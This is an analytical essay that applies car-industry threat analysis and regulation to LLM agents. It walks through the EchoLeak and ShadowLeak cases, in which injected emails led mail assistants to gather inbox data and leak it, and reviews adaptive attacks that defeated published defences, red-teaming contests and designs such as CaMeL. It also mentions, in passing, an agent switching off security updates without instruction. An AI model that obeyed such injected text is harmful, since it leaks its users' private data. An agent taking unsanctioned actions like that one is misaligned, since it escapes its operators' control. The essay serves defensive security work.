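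For the other factors, the attacker needs only an ordinary computer (0) and no inside knowledge (0), but finding a way past three safeguards takes an expert (6). Reddy and Gujral's timeline places the discovery, the working demonstration and the report to Microsoft all in January 2025, which suggests the work took up to a month (4). The total is 11, so feasibility is high. Combined with severe impact, this makes the risk critical.

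This result depends heavily on the estimate of time, and the timeline does not show when Aim Security began looking. If the work took between one and six months, elapsed time would score 17 instead of 4 and the total would be 24, which means low feasibility and a medium risk. That would move the rating by two levels. Röttgermann and colleagues expect different experts to choose different values, and point out that a numerical scheme cannot remove that uncertainty.

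Other scoring systems have the same problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records two official scores for EchoLeak on CVSS, the common ten-point scale for software flaws. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores are for an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no user action.

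### The Jeep attack on the same scale

The attack on the Jeep looks much harder. Valasek and Miller call their paper the culmination of three years of research into car security, and Fortune (2015) reported that they had spent the past year on connected vehicles. Both periods exceed six months, which scores 19. The work took experts (6) and specialised equipment (4), including mechanics' tools. The other two factors score zero because anyone could buy the car they used, and they could reach it at any time over the mobile network.

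The table compares this with the mail assistant. The "follower" columns show the scores for someone who repeats an attack that others have already worked out. All the figures are estimates.

| Factor | Jeep, discoverers | Jeep, follower | Mail assistant, discoverers | Mail assistant, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
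| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High | High |
| Risk, if impact is severe | Low (2) | High (4) | Critical (5) | Critical (5) |

The Jeep attack has very low feasibility when rated by the effort its discoverers put in. Assuming standard equipment would only bring the total down to 25, which still means very low feasibility. The risk value is therefore 2, although an attacker who disables brakes could kill someone. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher. A maker that followed this practice would not have fixed the flaw that led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

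A cruder method would have done better here. Another of the standard's examples considers only how close the attacker must get, and rates every attack over a network as high and every attack that needs physical contact as very low. The remaining example uses part of CVSS. It multiplies values for distance (V), complexity (C), privileges required (P) and user interaction (U):

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

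An attack that requires physical contact has an attack vector value (V) of 0.20. Breier and Hou calculate that its exploitability (E) then cannot exceed 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. A network attack can score as high as 3.89. Both methods would flag the Jeep and the mail assistant. But they would also rate an open port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet as very hard to attack, only because the attacker has to plug in a cable.

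### Once the attack is known

A general weakness of the points method is that it rates the same attack differently for its discoverer and for those who follow. Breier and Hou show this with an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car computer while it checks new software. The attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker. For a follower, it scores 11 (high) if they own the car, 15 (medium) if they work in a garage, and 21 (low) if they are a stranger who would have to remove the computer unnoticed. The same chip flaw therefore receives all four possible ratings, depending on who attacks and what others have already published.

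Smart card certifiers deal with this by rating the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't separate the two, so Breier and Hou propose rating every hardware attack by the work of repeating it, unless evidence shows that each new target requires fresh research. A car may stay on the road for well over a decade, which gives an attack method plenty of time to spread. Their rule would have raised the Jeep attack to a risk of 4, because someone who obtained the finished software from another attacker might need only a day, moderate skill and ordinary equipment, for a total of 3.

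Repeating someone else's attack on an agent can be as simple as copying a text, but the provider of a hosted service can fix the flaw for all users at once. Microsoft repaired Copilot before the details of EchoLeak came out, so copying that particular email achieved nothing. Others could still copy the idea. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, in which an injected email led Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link that the user had to click. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it in July. Six months later, Aim Security had a version that needed no click.

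The idea also worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* places alongside EchoLeak, an email with hidden instructions made the agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside web address. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, with no known victims. A follower rating for a mail assistant should therefore assume an attacker who knows the general method but has to find new wording, which takes more effort than copying an attack but much less than inventing the method.

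Language models can also help with that wording. An attacker who has a model write and test variations needs less time and skill, and each reduction lowers the score even if the assistant has not changed.

The points also measure the effort behind a successful attack without accounting for the chance that an attempt fails. An injected email may work on one attempt and fail on the next. For hardware, repeated attempts count as elapsed time. One attack that Breier and Hou cite needed about 300,000 attempts over three days to copy the software of an instrument cluster. Repeating an email takes almost no time. If one message in a hundred succeeded and each attempt were independent, the probability that at least one of 300 messages would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can vary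 the text. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of injections may therefore leave the rating unchanged.

The table also does not account for the number of victims. Its five factors describe the work of attacking one target, but a text that works on one company's assistant may work on every other company's copy. Breier and Hou treat this separately and call it leverage. Leverage is local if the effect stays within one vehicle, and extended if it reaches others or defeats a check that other protections depend on. Weaknesses in a hosted model will usually have extended leverage, since all customers share the model.

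In Breier and Hou's scheme, the maker must demonstrate resistance with test results when extended leverage is combined with major or severe impact. Until it has those results, analysts score the attack as if there were no specific protection against it. A description of the protection does not count, because it shows only that the protection exists. This rule suits agents well. The classifier, link filter and list of permitted domains that EchoLeak bypassed would all have looked reassuring in a design document, but an analyst who gave them no credit would have rated the attack path as highly feasible from the start.

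Even good test results go out of date. TARA treats feasibility as a property of the design, to be reassessed when the design changes or somebody publishes an attack. Breier and Hou's figures show that this is already a simplification for cars. For an agent on a hosted model, any update by the developer can also raise or lower feasibility. An agent's rating should therefore record the model version and the date of the tests behind it.

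### Threat lists made for agents

Security teams that assess agents often start from a published list of threats. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has one for agents, with entries such as memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, covers an agent system layer by layer and adds risks that arise from autonomy and from interactions between agents. OWASP's list is easier to use as a checklist, but MAESTRO is more useful for finding where in a system a problem might occur.

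Stappen and colleagues, who work at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, object that both mix up things that TARA keeps separate. They find that most of OWASP's entries name a method of attack, while others name a consequence. "Memory poisoning" describes the attacker's method but not what the victim loses, which might be private data, money or accurate information. An engineer who has checked every entry still cannot tell whether she has considered every asset or every attack path.

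The EchoLeak attack supports them. Reddy and Gujral matched its steps to five categories in another OWASP list, the ten main risks of applications built on language models: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, disclosure of sensitive information, and overreliance. Only the disclosure is a loss. A team that used these categories as its list of risks would count the attack five times, and might mark four as treated while the documents could still leak.

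The objection also applies to R155. Annex 5 has separate entries for attackers using a server to reach a vehicle and for the loss of data held on servers, but lists the same methods under both, such as staff abusing their access. This overlap does little harm because carmakers use the annex to check a finished TARA rather than to derive it. Lists for agents can serve the same purpose. A team that has worked from assets to attack paths can check OWASP's entries for anything it missed.

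Stappen and colleagues would start with the people who could be harmed. They derive seven kinds of asset from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including health, privacy, economic resources and reputation, and look for ways each could be harmed. One advantage is that this covers people who never use the agent, such as the employees whose records the personnel manager's assistant can read.

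### Paths that no diagram shows

Xie and Wang's procedure assumes that analysts can find every attack path by tracing connections inwards from each interface, which is optimistic even for cars. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* that human analysts overlook unusual attacks and carry assumptions over from one system to another, and that fixed threat libraries lack the detail to cover individual components. They built a system that uses language models to generate attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into steps. In four industry projects, the system found 11 attack paths that testers confirmed and the manufacturers and suppliers then closed.

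Those paths ran through ports, chips and software that an engineer can examine. In the mail assistant, the decisive step happens inside the model. A diagram can show that the email goes into the model and an answer comes out, but not which emails will produce which answers. Every part of EchoLeak's route was present in Copilot's architecture, and Microsoft had put a safeguard at each stage, but nobody could tell from the architecture that a particular text would pass them all.

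Stappen and colleagues' own tool can show that an attack route exists but not how well a safeguard blocks it. It represents an agent system as a network of actors and data stores and searches for the easiest route from an attacker to a victim, including the triggers along the way. It treats every connection as equally exploitable and assumes that the architecture stays fixed. The researchers have not yet tested it on systems in use.

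An analyst can start with what the agent can access and do, rather than trying to predict the texts it will receive. David C's advice to imagine the attacker in direct control of the tools leads to the same starting point. The analyst then assumes that any text from a stranger could cause any permitted action, and asks which of those actions would damage an asset.

This approach fails for the personnel manager's assistant if the analyst applies it carelessly. The assistant has permission to search mail, open files and answer its user. An attacker who controlled only those three functions could not send data out of the company, so the analyst would conclude that the health records are safe. But in EchoLeak, the data left through the program that displayed the answer, which most inventories would not list as a tool.

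The approach works if "permitted actions" includes everything that other software does automatically with the model's output. The analyst would then notice that displaying an answer can send a request to an outside server. She could record the attack path and rate it as highly feasible without knowing how an email might get past the classifier, because the assistant reads strangers' mail, can open confidential files, and can cause outside requests through its answers. For ShadowLeak, listing only the agent's tools would have been enough, since they included both the mailbox and a web browser.

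This method misses some harms unless the list of assets is broad enough. For example, an injected email might lead the assistant to give its user a false account number for a supplier. No data leaves the company and the assistant does nothing except answer, so the analyst has to include the correctness of answers among the assets. The damage then depends on whether the user checks the number. The method is also little help in ranking risks when an agent has very wide permissions. If a coding agent may run any command on a machine, the list of permitted actions is one line long and every asset on the machine is at risk.

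Starting from permitted actions covers actions an agent takes without instruction, but the points table cannot rate these because expertise, equipment and window of opportunity all describe an attacker. When an agent switches off security updates to keep a server running, for example, there is no attacker to score. The company can still rate the impact as TARA prescribes, but it has to estimate the likelihood from tests of the agent and records of what similar agents have done.

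## Choosing protective measures

Paragraph 7.3.4 of R155 requires a carmaker to protect the vehicle type against every risk identified in its risk assessment, using proportionate measures. Annex 5 lists measures for the vehicle in Part B and for what lies outside it, such as servers and staff, in Part C. Each row pairs a threat from Part A with one or more numbered measures. The carmaker must use a listed measure if it is relevant to an identified risk. If the measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the carmaker must find another that is appropriate. For approvals first issued before July 2024, a carmaker could also replace a technically unfeasible measure if it gave the authority its assessment of feasibility.

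The tables are based on the assumption that a specific measure can close, or nearly close, a known weakness. That is mostly true for stolen keys, open ports and forged updates. Prompt injection has no such measure, so a company securing an agent has to choose among partial ones.

### What three of the measures assume

Measure M10 requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. The annex prescribes it against forged messages, injected code, information from untrusted sources and malicious messages from other vehicles. A digital signature makes both checks possible. The sender uses a secret key to compute a value from the message, and the receiver uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. Relying on M10 therefore means assuming that an unaltered message from the right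 sender is safe to act on. That is reasonable for a car, where a signed message about another vehicle's speed contains a number in a fixed place and the software can reject an impossible value.

Access control (M7 and M8) keeps unauthorised people away from a vehicle's code and from personal or critical data. It relies on the holder of an access right deciding how to use it. When an attacker hijacks an agent, the request still comes from the proper account with a valid access right, but the attacker has chosen its purpose. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

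No numbered measure specifically covers network separation. Part A lists ways around it as a threat, and the corresponding measure in Part B, M23, is to follow best practice in development, system design and integration. In practice, engineers put the entertainment unit and the brakes on different networks and let a gateway pass only a short list of messages between them. This assumes they know in advance which messages the systems need to exchange. But an agent is useful because it connects systems in ways nobody listed beforehand. A company can keep its mail server and its file server on separate networks, but the assistant's software still combines content from both in the text it passes to the model.

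### A genuine message with a hostile instruction

Suppose the mail assistant accepts only signed messages from known correspondents, and the caterer's mail server signs everything it sends. An attacker who has broken into the caterer's account can send an injected instruction with a valid signature. Even without access to the account, an attacker could hide the instruction in the text of a supplier's brochure, which the caterer might innocently forward. In both cases the signature check works as designed. Similarly, an encrypted connection proves that a web page came from the hotel's site, but any guest may have written the review on it.

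A company that followed the row on untrusted information would install signature checks, but a genuine email could still hijack its assistant. Paragraph 7.3.4 would then require another appropriate measure, though it could not specify one.

For example, one row in the regulation's Part C covers break-ins to servers, gives SQL attacks as an example, and refers manufacturers to OWASP for suitable controls. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from input. This works whatever the input contains, so they need not guess what attackers will write. David C recalls that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Language models lack a firm boundary between data and instructions, so the fear is that they will go through a similar wave of breaches with no such remedy to end it.

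David C therefore advises developers to rely more on ordinary software that restricts what the system can do than on keeping hostile text away from the model, and advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Blocking known bad phrases achieves little because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C adds, a language model may be the wrong tool.

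### Teaching the model to resist

Developers try to make hijacking less likely in several ways. They mark outside text as data, or repeat the user's request after it. They train the model on examples of injected text so that it ignores them. They also filter the agent's input, usually with a smaller model trained to recognise injections. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably prompted it.

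All these defences leave the decision to a learned model, which an attacker can study and mislead. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. In an attack competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69 percent.

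The researchers deliberately gave their attackers advantages that few real attackers would have, including large computing budgets and, for the filters, the filter's own confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who learned only whether an injection had worked and had six rounds to improve it. The tests used AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks while reading planted injections. The study's figures below are for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

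| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell data from instructions | About 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
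| DataFilter | Removes injected instructions from incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool use, partly on the judgement of a model | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

Both studies tested PIGuard. The stronger attacker got past it 71 percent of the time, though the two experiments also used different models. Agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks when protected by PIGuard or a similar filter from Protect AI, because the filters also removed harmless text that the agents needed.

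Models themselves have become much harder to hijack since then. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in a large public competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, then tested seven models against a stronger attacker made up of 16 cooperating agents, with up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66 scenarios, while the other six resisted in between 1 and 10.

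The results depended heavily on which model did the attacking. When Google's researchers limited the attacker to 150 attempts and used weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios. When they used Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself, it resisted in 87. An unchanged product can therefore become less resistant when someone else releases a better model. The test was harsh in some respects, because Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models and the injected goals were harmless actions, such as logging a health reading, which a model has less reason to refuse than theft. Kurakin and colleagues still conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone.

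An experiment with simpler technology supports them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups meant to protect embedded secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that succeeded used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such code can easily recognise a known password but would have more trouble with a health record that the model had paraphrased.

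### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

The row of R155's annex most useful for agents covers an attacker who tricks an owner or mechanic into enabling an attack. It prescribes measure M18, which requires makers to define roles and access rights on the principle of least privilege. Each person gets only the access their work requires, so tricking them achieves little. A company can limit an agent's access in the same way, because any message the agent reads might deceive it.

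David C reports a strict version of this rule from an online discussion, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. A stranger who emails the user can only show them a message, so an assistant that reads the email should be unable to search the user's files or send anything. These limits would hold even if the email completely fooled the model, but they would remove most reasons for having an assistant. A milder version restricts the tools according to the user's request. Progent, one of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, does this and reduces task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 7.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

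Restricted access also protects against actions that nobody instructed. An agent without permission to change update settings cannot switch off security updates to keep a server running, whatever led it to try.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns least privilege into a test that a developer can apply to a design. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

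- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes things or communicates with the outside.

A mail assistant that reads strangers' email, searches the inbox and sends replies combines untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. Meta gives three ways to avoid this combination. The assistant could read only messages from trustworthy senders, work without any private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft.

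An assistant that reads only messages from trusted senders has the same weakness as M10, because an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account. Denying the assistant private data protects better, but it could then hardly manage an inbox. Restricting what it sends leaves it more useful, but this works only if the developer has found every route by which data can leave. The personnel manager's assistant from the EchoLeak example has property C even without a tool for sending, because displaying its answers can contact outside servers. Meta's travel-assistant example closes this route by allowing only web addresses supplied by trusted sources and none that the agent has constructed.

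An agent can also change from one pair of properties to another during a session. Meta describes an agent that first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its outside connection and gains access to those systems. Text injected in the first stage may still affect the agent's work, but the agent can no longer send data out. Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. The rule does not cover, for example, an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers.

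### When people approve by habit

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person or another reliable check supervises it. Asking the user to confirm actions is the easiest limit to add, and it takes only the user's time. It fails if the user stops reading the requests. Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning, but gives no figures on how often this happens.

Users get into the habit of approving requests without reading them because hostile requests are rare. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile. The user will see a hostile request about once in 250 working days. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.99 percent of the time and would get more done. Even careful reading may not catch a hostile request. In the WhatsApp attack, the confirmation window showed only the harmless beginning of a message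 that contained stolen data.

Asking the user for confirmation is more likely to work if the developer limits it to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to new recipients. Ordinary software should write the request, using the actual recipient and the complete content, because a manipulated model might describe the action misleadingly. Meta acknowledges that confirmation still does not suit an agent that works in the background while its user is away.

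### CaMeL, traced through one task

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, uses separate models for planning and reading. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out every step. It never reads the emails or files. A quarantined model extracts information from them but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

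The interpreter also labels every piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sources label, which records where a value came from, and a Readers label, which records who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policies.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the guest list to the contact named in the caterer's latest email. The privileged model might write a four-line plan.

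| Line of the plan | Who or what does it | Source of the result | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the caterer's latest email | Mail tool | Caterer | User, caterer |
| 2. Extract the contact's address from it | Quarantined model | Caterer, through line 1 | User, caterer |
| 3. Open the guest list | File tool | User's files | User, two colleagues |
| 4. Send the guest list to that address | Mail tool, if the policy permits | | |

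If the email contains an instruction to forward a bank statement, the quarantined model may well treat it as a command. But the model cannot call a tool, and the interpreter uses its output only as an address. The plan has no line that forwards a bank statement, so the agent does not forward one. The fixed plan alone provides this protection, without labels.

A subtler email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the contact's. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection cannot add tool calls to a fixed plan, but can produce a wrong answer that the plan then uses. Here line 4 would send the guest list to the attacker. The labels can prevent this if a policy requires the recipient of a message to be among the permitted readers of its content. The interpreter would then block the message because the attacker is not a permitted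 reader.

The real contact is not a permitted reader either, so the policy also blocks the legitimate version of the task until the user approves it. The company could relax the policy to accept any address in the caterer's email, but then the attacker's address would pass too, because the interpreter has no information about either address except that it came from that email.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

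*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports the same trade-off from a new run of CaMeL on AgentDojo. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With policies off, one model let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, obtained a much better result without any policies. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when every agent used it. The two findings are compatible if most of AgentDojo's own attacks ask for an extra action, which CaMeL's fixed plan blocks without policies. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were also against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger,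 adaptive attacks might have succeeded. Ma and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, and found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested.

CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models tested. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the caterer's email says that guest lists now go through a web form, an ordinary assistant can open the form, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan allowed for it.

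*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) predicted that planning in advance would make an assistant only slightly less useful in most applications, provided it could write a rich and flexible enough plan. The measured losses suggest that models often cannot write such plans, although stronger models come closer. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that adjust the prompt or filter the input, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

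Some attacks remain possible even when CaMeL works as designed:

- **Chains of agents.** One agent may put text from an outside source into its instructions to another, which then treats the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each used CaMeL. An instruction hidden in a database caused the last one to email job applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels brought the success rate on their benchmark down to zero, at a further cost of 3.2 points in completed maintenance tasks.
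- **Choices within the plan.** If the plan says "do this if the answer is yes, otherwise do that", an injection can influence which branch the agent takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that secret information can leak through such a choice if the labels follow the data but ignore the branches.
- **The text of a reply.** The quarantined model may draft a message that the plan sends to a legitimate recipient. *Design Patterns* points out that an attacker could use the draft to carry secrets, or new injections aimed at the user's colleagues.

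CaMeL is also little help when the user asks the agent to take instructions from outside. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the run reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the model wrote a plan that could carry out whatever the file requested, so the file's author controlled the agent. Vague requests weaken filters too, since an injection in a to-do list can look like any other item on it. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2 percent when the user left the choice of action to the outside content.

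The privileged model can also write a bad plan even without an attacker. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that examines the whole plan before any tool runs. The check can enforce a rule such as "never disconnect a computer without approval", and if the plan breaks that rule, return it to the model for repair. This would stop an uninstructed action only if somebody had written a rule against it.

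### Choosing limits for the personnel manager's assistant

The owner of the personnel manager's assistant can compare measures by asking what happens once an email has fooled the model.

| Measure | Once the model is fooled | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model or a filter | Gives no further protection | Little with a trained model; many ordinary tasks with some filters |
| No access to health records | Holds | She has to look up the records herself |
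| Separate sessions for outside mail and health records | Holds if software enforces it and nothing passes between sessions | Answers that need both |
| No outside links or images in answers | Holds against leaks through the display | Pictures and clickable links |
| CaMeL | Blocks extra actions; stops misuse of planned ones only with strict policies | Speed, and tasks that need a change of plan |
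| Her confirmation before data leaves | Holds only if she notices the problem | Time |

The easiest effective measure is probably to remove outside links and images, since this assistant has no other way to send data out. Separate sessions would add a second barrier in case the developer overlooked another route. A resistant model is still worth having because it reduces how often the other measures are needed, but the owner should not lower the feasibility rating to "very low" on that basis.

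These limits on data leaving the company would not stop an injected email from putting a false supplier account number into an answer. The company could still prevent the loss by setting its payment system to pay only into accounts that somebody has already checked with the supplier by telephone.

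## Testing before deployment

A carmaker that has chosen its protective measures must show that they work before it can sell the car. R155 requires the maker to carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests (paragraph 7.3.6), and the approval authority must refuse approval if the maker has not done so. The maker submits documents describing the tests and their results. The authority, or a test organisation working for it (a "technical service"), then tests a vehicle, alone or with the maker, to verify that it has the documented measures (paragraph 5.1.2).

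UNECE's text requires the authority to test by sampling rather than repeat every test. The sample must focus on, but not be limited to, the risks rated high in the risk assessment. The text sets no number of tests and no pass mark. Instead, each authority tells the others, through a shared database, what minimum performance it requires.

Authorities use the risk ratings to choose which attacks to test, so a mistaken rating also weakens the tests. The Jeep attack had a risk value of 2 out of 5 when rated by its discoverers' effort, so an authority might never have chosen to test for it. The leak from the personnel manager's assistant was rated critical and would be near the top of the list of attacks to test.

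### Why one car can stand for the rest

Testing one car makes sense because every car of the type runs the same code, and the code is deterministic, so the same input in the same state produces the same output. If the network gateway in the test car rejects a forged brake message, the gateways in all the other cars will reject it too, both today and next year. The authority can also check at any time how each factory makes sure that its cars match the approved type, and normally does so every three years.

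Even in cars, some attacks depend on chance. The attack on an instrument cluster that took about 300,000 attempts worked by disturbing a chip at the right moment. But engineers know roughly where to expect such effects, and most of a car's defences either block a given message or let it through.

An agent can respond differently to the same email at different times, because its software usually picks each token partly at random from those the model rates as likely. Some of the carmaker's reasoning still applies, since customers of a hosted model share one model, and testing for one customer provides considerable evidence for another with the same configuration. But a single run is weak evidence of how the agent will respond next time, and an agent that resists one email may not resist a differently worded one.

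### What hijacking tests have found

CAISI, the AI centre at NIST (since renamed CAISSI), showed how much a test result depends on the choice of attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), it tested an agent on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11 percent of the time.

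The staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then designed new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so that the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the tasks used to write them. The strongest new attack succeeded against the same agent 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked on the banking, chat and travel tasks, although nobody had designed them for those.

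CAISI also compared five things an attacker might want the agent to do. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57 percent of the time, rising to 80 percent when CAISI made 25 attempts at each. Success rates varied widely between tasks. The agent was easy to trick into downloading and running a malicious program, which could open the way to many further attacks. It was much harder to make it send out the user's largest files, delete the originals and email a ransom demand. CAISI warns against dismissing that attack, because it would do so much damage. Its low success rate may also be partly due to the number of steps, in which case a more capable agent might complete it more often.

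A public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with AISI and several model developers tested many more attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that resistance differed sharply between models and that more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

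An attempt counted as a success only if the agent caused the harm and, in most scenarios, also gave its user an answer that showed no sign of it. The table compares the most and least resistant models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Attempts that counted as a success | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that led to the harmful action, hidden or not | 1–3% | About 16% |
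| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

The same results therefore give a figure for Claude Opus 4.5 of 0.5 percent if one counts attempts, or 35 percent if one counts scenarios. For a fraudulent payment, the count that includes visible attacks is more useful, because the money may be gone before the user reads the answer.

The participants had some advantages over real attackers because they could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they could not adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks, not as forecasts of how often attacks succeed in practice.

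Gray Swan has held further rounds of the contest, up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also organised a three-week public contest in which participants attacked agents together with the software that surrounds them in real products. Such results are more useful to a company choosing an agent, because a model's resistance to attack is only one part of a product's defences.

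### Repeated attempts and clean test runs

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1 percent and the attacker makes 100 attempts, P is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The same reasoning shows how many tests a company needs. If p were 0.1 percent, the chance of no successes in n trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at about 3,000 trials. A tester who has seen no success in 3,000 trials can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.1 percent. When no attack succeeds, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. If one attack succeeds, the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same statement.

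| Trials without a success | p could still be as high as | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 949 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The row for 949 trials corresponds to the AgentDojo attacks that GPT-5.5 resisted without CaMeL. The row for 129 fits a figure from Claude Opus 5's system card, the developer's published report on its tests of the new model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a real improvement, but if each scenario counts as one trial, the true success rate for attacks could still be above 2 percent. In a broader Gray Swan test, 2.0 percent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

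Even a low p may be too high for an agent that reads a lot of hostile mail. If p is 0.1 percent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5 percent, p would have to be about 0.005 percent, and demonstrating that would take more than 58,000 trials without a success.

### Why real attackers do not fit the formulas

The first formula's predictions can be far from published results for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for an agent that operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The table compares these figures and CAISI's result with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

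| Agent's model | Success in 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
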